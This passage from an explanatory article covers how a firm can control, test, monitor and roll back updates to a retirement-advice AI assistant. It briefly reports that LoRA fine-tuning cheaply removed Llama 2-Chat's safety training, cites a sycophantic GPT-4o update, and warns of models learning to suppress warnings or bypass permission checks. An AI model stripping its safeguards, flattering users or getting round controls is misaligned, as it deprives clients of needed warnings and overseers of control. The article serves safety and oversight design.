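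The firm should enforce these permissions in the database as well as in the save function. The assistant's own account should have no write access to any shared store. Sure recommends enforcing permissions wherever a system retrieves information, stores memories or uses tools, as well as in the user interface. Otherwise, an assistant with a tool that runs commands under an engineer's account could bypass the save function.

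### Confining what a model learns

Write permissions can't separate what a model has learned in training, because the weights have no named fields. Developers have two main ways to confine learning to part of a model.

The first is to train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, as LoRA does. The developer leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

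W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

An adapter can change any of the model's behaviour without altering the base weights. For an input x, the adapted layer produces Wx + BAx, and the second term can cancel or reverse the first. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. An adapter therefore needs the same release tests as a fully retrained model.

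Those tests need enough cases. Sarkar trained an adapter to improve a small model's answers, then measured what share of the cases that needed a human the model handed to one. The share fell from 100% to 50% in one run and rose from 50% to 100% in a nearly identical run. Each run had eight tasks, and only about a quarter of them needed a human, so a single task could account for either result.

The second method is gradient routing, which Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed in 2024. Normally every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask m, which depends on the example and determines which weights it may change. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

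θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · m(xₜ) ⊙ ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies each weight's proposed change by its own entry in the mask. An entry of 0 blocks the change and an entry of 1 allows it. A developer could send everything the model learns from client conversations into a reserved set of weights, then delete those weights if necessary.

Cloud and colleagues showed that deleting the reserved part of a small language model weakened its ability on the chosen subject. The method worked even when the researchers had labelled only some of the relevant examples, because what the model learned from similar unlabelled examples tended to end up in the same part. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used an improved version of the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, this version gave a better balance between removing biology and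 keeping other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Relearning biology also took seven times as many training steps as it did after a conventional unlearning method.

Both studies used small models, and neither tested whether the method can confine a habit such as softening warnings. The reserved weights also affect answers for as long as they remain in use. Gradient routing might eventually make it easier to remove what a model learned from clients, but it can't replace suitability rules in code. An advisory firm that rents its model usually can't use the method, because the firm doesn't control the supplier's training.

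### A permission table for the retirement assistant

The table below shows one defensible allocation for the retirement assistant. "Automatic" means software may make the change without a person's approval. "After review" means a named person decides whether to make the change. "Forbidden" means the signal may not change the component.

| Component | Corrected pension figure | Wish for more risk | Thumbs-down on a warning |
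|---|---|---|---|
| Client profile | **Automatic** if the scheme's records confirm it; otherwise staff check it | **After review**: an adviser checks that she understands the possible loss | **Forbidden**: a click says nothing about her finances |
| Conversation memory | **Forbidden**: a second copy could contradict the profile | **Automatic**: a dated summary of both sides, which recommendations can't use | **Forbidden**: her warnings could disappear |
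| Document library | **Forbidden**: the figure is private and wrong for other people | **Forbidden**: her preference is not a fact about investments | **After review**: an editor may clarify a confusing explanation |
| System instructions | **Forbidden**: they apply to every client | **Forbidden**: they would steer every client towards shares | **After review**: compliance may approve clearer wording that keeps the warning |
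| Training data and reward model | **After review**: with her consent and an invented figure, as an example of reading a statement | **After review**: with her consent, advisers may write a good answer to a similar request | **Forbidden**: the model would learn to avoid unwelcome warnings |
| Model weights | **After review**: only through an adapter trained on approved examples | **After review**: only through an adapter trained on approved examples | **Forbidden**: everyone's warnings could weaken |
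| Suitability rules and product list | **Forbidden**: one client's income is no reason to change a general limit | **Forbidden**: wanting risk does not make losses affordable | **Forbidden**: disliking a warning does not make an investment suitable |
| Safeguards | **Forbidden**: required warnings do not depend on one pension | **Forbidden**: she needs the warnings more if she takes more risk | **Forbidden**: the most unwelcome warnings would go first |
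| Human escalation | **Forbidden**: a mismatch can trigger a referral but can't change the conditions for one | **Forbidden**: confident clients could lose access to an adviser | **Forbidden**: complaints would reduce referrals |

Firms could reasonably differ on several cells. A small firm might forbid all training on clients' conversations, because the gain from a few hundred examples may not justify the privacy risk and the cost of testing. Another might switch off conversation memory and accept that clients must repeat themselves. A firm could also treat a client's request for less risk differently from a request for more. Reducing risk at once respects the client's limits, but a client who asks just after a market fall may sell at a low price and miss the recovery.

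The escalation row could be less strict about additions. A firm might let software add conditions for referral automatically but allow only compliance reviewers to remove them.

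## Testing, monitoring and reversing an update

Many cells in the permission table read "after review", and reviewers need evidence to decide. For a change that affects every client, most of that evidence comes from the release test. The update must meet the test's pass mark before clients receive it.

### How many cases a release test needs

Suppose the retirement firm will accept at most one unsuitable recommendation in 1,000. It gives the new version 3,000 test cases, each with a client's circumstances and a question, and qualified advisers find nothing unsuitable in the answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when

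p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a version passes 3,000 test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because a version with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without a failure. At a 0.1% failure rate, a firm that makes 200,000 recommendations a year could give 200 clients unsuitable advice.

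Requiring zero failures also rejects good versions. A version with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the firm's limit, has only a 55% chance of passing 3,000 cases without a failure. If the firm uses 7,800 cases and allows three failures, the upper bound on the failure rate stays at about 0.1%, and this version passes 93% of the time.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, that they resemble real clients, and that the advisers mark them correctly. Three thousand rewordings of 30 clients' questions cover only 30 situations. If the advisers notice only 80% of unsuitable recommendations, the bound rises to 0.125%. Marking 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours, so the firm should let ordinary code check the cap on shares and the product list, and have the advisers mark only what code can't judge.

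Revised instructions and updated documents need testing as much as a new model does. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends separate tests for separate risks, such as factual errors, advice outside the product's scope and leaks of private data. An update can pass its tests and still have a fault they don't measure, as OpenAI found when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

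### Testing one update after another

A 5% chance of passing a bad update is tolerable once but adds up over a series. Suppose the firm tests 20 updates, and each has a failure rate exactly at the unacceptable limit. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The firm can correct for this by limiting each bad update's chance of passing to 0.25%, which keeps the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates passes just under 5%. Each update then needs about 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000.

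This correction does not prevent the gradual decline in the monthly warnings example, where 12 updates each lost 0.5 percentage points, for a total loss of 6. Comparing each update with the original version limits the total loss to 0.5 points, apart from sampling error. If about 99% of answers are acceptable and the firm tests two equally good versions on separate sets of 3,000 cases, sampling error alone will typically make their scores differ by about a quarter of a point, half that limit.

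*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this decline in simulations. It calls the decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the last. The simulated software classified patients as sick or healthy and got about 79% of each group right. An update was acceptable if it was better on one group and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one group and gained 1.25 on the other, switching which group lost each time.

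When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and accuracy fell to about 72% on both groups. When it compared each update with the original version, accuracy stayed at about 78%.

Comparing updates only with the original also has a weakness, because a version can lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. In another simulation, the software started at 70%, and the proposed updates got better at first, then alternated between worse and better. The software ended at 75% under a rule that compared each update only with the original, and at 80% under a rule that required each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version. The retirement firm's change plan compares a new model with the first approved version and the current one, and the firm should also compare it with the best version so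 far.

Strict rules slow down good updates. When every proposal improved accuracy by 4 points, average accuracy over the whole simulation was 75% under the strict rule and 77% under a rule that compared each proposal only with the latest version. Feng and colleagues suggest that an automatic rule could handle frequent updates while experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees of such controls on accumulated error hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Clients' questions change after a market crash or a pension reform, so the firm has to add new test cases and run the old versions on them too. It therefore needs to keep the old versions working, which may be impossible if a supplier retires the model.

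### Using the same test cases again

Good test cases are expensive, so a firm will be tempted to use one set for every update. If it does, its engineers will gradually learn what passes that set, even if they never see the cases.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted the model a little at a time and kept going in any direction that passed the test. With an ordinary test for each change, at least one inferior version was approved in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

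The remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed, and to make the pass mark stricter to allow for the number of tests. This number must include every test the developer could have run, because the developer can choose each version in light of earlier results. With 15 pass-or-fail tests in a row, the possible sequences of results could lead to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests.

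Dividing the permitted error equally among all these tests is safe but rejects many beneficial updates. In a simulation with 800 cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, it approved only two on average. The best method approved 5.5, by transferring the error allowance of a passed test to later ones and accounting for how similar the versions were. This method requires the developer to write down an updating plan in advance, as a change plan does.

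Engineers can't easily fix a model if they're told only that it failed. The retirement firm could give them one set of cases to study and reserve another for release decisions, telling them only whether the model passed or failed on the reserved set. It should replace some of the reserved cases each year.

### Updates that must prove they are safe

A firm can also build the safety test into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that satisfy

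Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the version it produces. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is above zero when a version has too much of it. The largest acceptable chance of producing a version with g above zero is δ. For the retirement assistant, g could be the rate of unsuitable recommendations minus 0.1%, with δ at 5%.

The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising version and the other to calculate an upper bound on g for that version. If the bound is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the new version. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the firm keeps the current one. The 5% applies to each run, so a team that runs the algorithm repeatedly until something passes faces the same problem as the firm with 20 updates.

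Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

They also simulated an insulin calculator for a person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. That speed depends on daily feedback, which retirement advice doesn't provide. The firm would therefore have to define g by something advisers can judge now, such as whether a recommendation fits the client's circumstances.

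In a later application to language models, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. During training they applied a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, which made the final version more likely to pass a test on prompts kept out of training. That test used the bound

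U = average harm score + t·s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on δ. Because of the square root, halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts.

The guarantee permits an unsafe model in up to 10% of trials, and none of the 30 trials produced one. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 9.5%, so the result only just supports the guarantee. Another experiment used 4,000 prompts for the safety test. In it, the method met all five of the researchers' limits on harm, while an earlier method without the test missed the two strictest. The researchers tried each limit only once, and all their models were small, with at most 3 billion weights.

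The guarantee covers the average harm score that a trained model gives to the system's answers. That average can be good even if a few answers are disastrous, and a model that can't detect unsuitable pension advice will score it as harmless. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change after release. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing about harms nobody thought to specify.

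### Why one test can't cover every client's history

All these tests treat the updated system as a single thing. With memory, the assistant's answer depends on the weights θ, the client's stored history h and her question q:

answer = f(θ, h, q)

A release test run with empty memories covers only new clients. If the assistant can hold just 20 notes, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of notes, or more than a million.

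According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, ethical discussion of adaptive medical software has mostly been confined to "the update problem", the question of whether a regulator should authorise only the version it reviewed or let the product go on learning.

Because the firm can't test every client's history, it could pick 3,000 clients at random, copy their profiles and notes into a test system with identifying details replaced, and ask it one question per client. If none of the recommendations is unsuitable, the average failure rate across current clients is probably below 0.1%.

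The overall failure rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is high. Suppose 1% of clients have recently been widowed, and the assistant gives one in ten of them unsuitable advice because their notes still describe a couple's finances. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 clients contains about 30 of these clients and, on average, three failures, but there is a 5% chance that it contains none. If the assistant fails one in 20 of them, that chance rises to 22%. The firm should therefore also test vulnerable groups separately. Testing 300 cases from one group and finding no failures puts an upper bound of about 1% on that group's failure rate.

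The firm can find some problems without an adviser's judgement by changing one item in a client's history and comparing the recommendations before and after. Adding a note that she prefers larger type should not change her share allocation, and lowering her pension from £12,000 to £9,000 should never raise the cap on shares. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and the firm can run it automatically on thousands of histories overnight.

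Sampling existing histories still misses the notes the assistant will write after the test. Shao and colleagues found that an agent can behave well for dozens of rounds before a stored lesson changes its behaviour. The firm can let simulated clients talk to the new version for a simulated year and then test it with the notes it wrote. But simulated clients behave as their designers expect, so the firm also has to monitor the new version with real clients.

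### Watching each component after release

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that monitors an AI system in use and estimates how much risk comes from each part of it. They define risk as expected harm, which means adding up the possible outcomes' harm, each multiplied by its probability. They then divide it among datasets, hardware and models:

R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M

The monitoring software predicts the system's next interactions, measures how much the real ones differ from its predictions, infers which component could explain the difference, and updates its estimates. The paper's example, a medication assistant, is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that the method would work with real patients.

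The three categories are too broad for the retirement assistant, because its memory, library and instructions can fail separately. Banerjee and Raju allow for extra components but acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify the source of a risk. If the assistant starts playing down losses, the cause could be the new weights, an edited instruction or a set of memory notes.

The firm has an advantage over an outside observer because it can swap components and run the same questions again. Suppose an adviser's check finds that the share of explanations that play down losses has risen from 1% in March to 4% in May. The firm restores one component at a time in a test system:

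| Component restored to its March version | Explanations that play down losses |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Model weights | 4% |
| System instructions | 1% |
| Document library | 4% |

The edited instructions are responsible here. If restoring either the weights alone or the instructions alone had brought the share back to 1%, the two changes would be harmful only in combination.

To notice the rise at all, the firm needs measurements for each component:

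| Component | What the firm monitors | First response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Results on a fixed set of cases, run every week | Restore the previous version |
| Client profile | Differences from pension schemes' records | Have staff check the affected fields |
| Conversation memory | Changes in advice when the notes are removed | Stop feeding notes to the model |
| Document library | Entries past their review date or different from the official source | Withdraw the entry |
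| System instructions | Any difference from the approved text | Restore the approved text |
| Human escalation | Referrals, by type of client | Send borderline cases to advisers |

Small samples give unreliable alarms. Suppose advisers read 200 explanations a week, and 1% of the explanations normally play down losses. The advisers would expect two bad explanations a week, or four if the rate doubled. But about one normal week in seven would have four or more by chance, so an alarm set at four would go off falsely about seven times a year. Over five weeks, they would expect 10 bad explanations at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 17 would then detect the doubling 78% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm, but clients would receive worse explanations during those five weeks.

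CENTRY would also let software reconfigure the monitored system when its risk estimates rise. Under the retirement firm's change plan, software could then withdraw an outdated library entry but not write a replacement.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

*FINRA's Key Challenges and Regulatory Considerations*, which predates AI advisers built on language models, suggests that brokers run a new model in parallel with the current one and retire the current one only after thorough validation. In the retirement firm, the old version would answer clients while the new one answered the same questions without clients seeing its answers. Code could compare the two recommendations and send the firm's advisers every case where the share allocation differed by more than 5 percentage points.

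The hidden version needs its own copy of the memory and profile. If it wrote to the originals, an unapproved model could change the advice clients receive from the approved one.

Running the old and new versions in parallel tests only the first answer well, because the client replies to what the old version told her. If the new version would have asked a different question, the firm doesn't learn how she would have responded. The firm can follow parallel running with a release to a small share of clients, under the same suitability rules. It should judge that release by advisers' reviews and corrected errors rather than by clients' ratings.

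### Reconstructing past advice

In 2031 the retirement client might complain that the assistant recommended too many shares in 2026. To answer her, the firm has to establish what the assistant knew and which rules it applied at the time. For each recommendation, the firm should keep:

- the complete input to the model, including the instructions, profile fields, memory notes and library passages;
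- the versions of the weights, suitability rules, portfolio formula and safeguards;
- the draft answer, any changes the safeguards made, and the final text she saw;
- the date and time, and the name of anyone who approved or edited the advice.

The firm has to save the text of each recommendation as well as the version numbers, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a supplier may change the model without renaming it. At 30 kilobytes each, 200,000 recommendations take up 6 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

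Each fact about a client needs two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the firm learned it. Suppose a client's pension was always £9,000, but the firm had £12,000 on file until 4 March. Its advice of 1 March was based on the higher figure, and would look reckless if the database had since overwritten that figure. Keeping both dates lets the firm ask whether it should have known about the mistake sooner.

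US brokers are legally required to keep records, and FINRA warns that chatbots may raise new questions about how to comply. If a memory note influenced a recommendation, the firm should keep a copy of the note even after removing it from the assistant's memory.

### Rolling back

Suppose the firm releases version 8 of its model on 1 May and discovers on 20 May that it plays down losses. Restoring version 7 takes minutes, but it leaves in place what version 8 wrote during those 19 days. One of version 8's conversation summaries says "client understands that market falls are temporary", and version 7 will receive that note at the start of the client's next session. Editors have also approved two library entries that version 8 drafted.

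The firm could return every store to its state on 30 April, but that would erase good changes along with bad ones. The client's pension figure, which her scheme confirmed on 10 May, would go back to £12,000. Each store therefore needs its own version history, and each item needs a label showing which model wrote it and who confirmed it. The firm can then treat the stores differently:

| Store | What the firm does |
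|---|---|
| Model weights | Restores version 7 |
| System instructions | Restores the text that passed its tests with version 7 |
| Conversation memory | Withdraws every note that version 8 wrote |
| Client profile | Keeps confirmed facts and rechecks unconfirmed ones that version 8 extracted |
| Document library | Withdraws entries that version 8 drafted until an editor has checked them again |

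If the firm rebuilds the withdrawn notes by having version 7 summarise the May conversations, the input will include version 8's misleading answers, and version 7 may repeat them. The firm should mark those answers as faulty before it generates new summaries. It should also look for later notes or documents that drew on the withdrawn notes.

Restoring an earlier model may also create a combination that nobody has tested. Version 7 passed its release test with the April library, but the May library may contain a new tax limit or a new type of product. The firm can prepare for this by testing every library update with the previous model as well as the current one. It also needs a way to operate without either model. FINRA recommends a fallback plan for when an AI application fails, which for the retirement firm could mean switching off recommendations and sending clients to human advisers.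 If the firm rents its model, its contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available for an agreed period.

Restoring the software does not correct the advice clients have already received. The firm has to list everyone who got a recommendation from version 8, recalculate each recommendation with confirmed facts, and have an adviser contact the clients whose result or warning was wrong. Some will already have bought shares because of the error, and the firm may owe them compensation.
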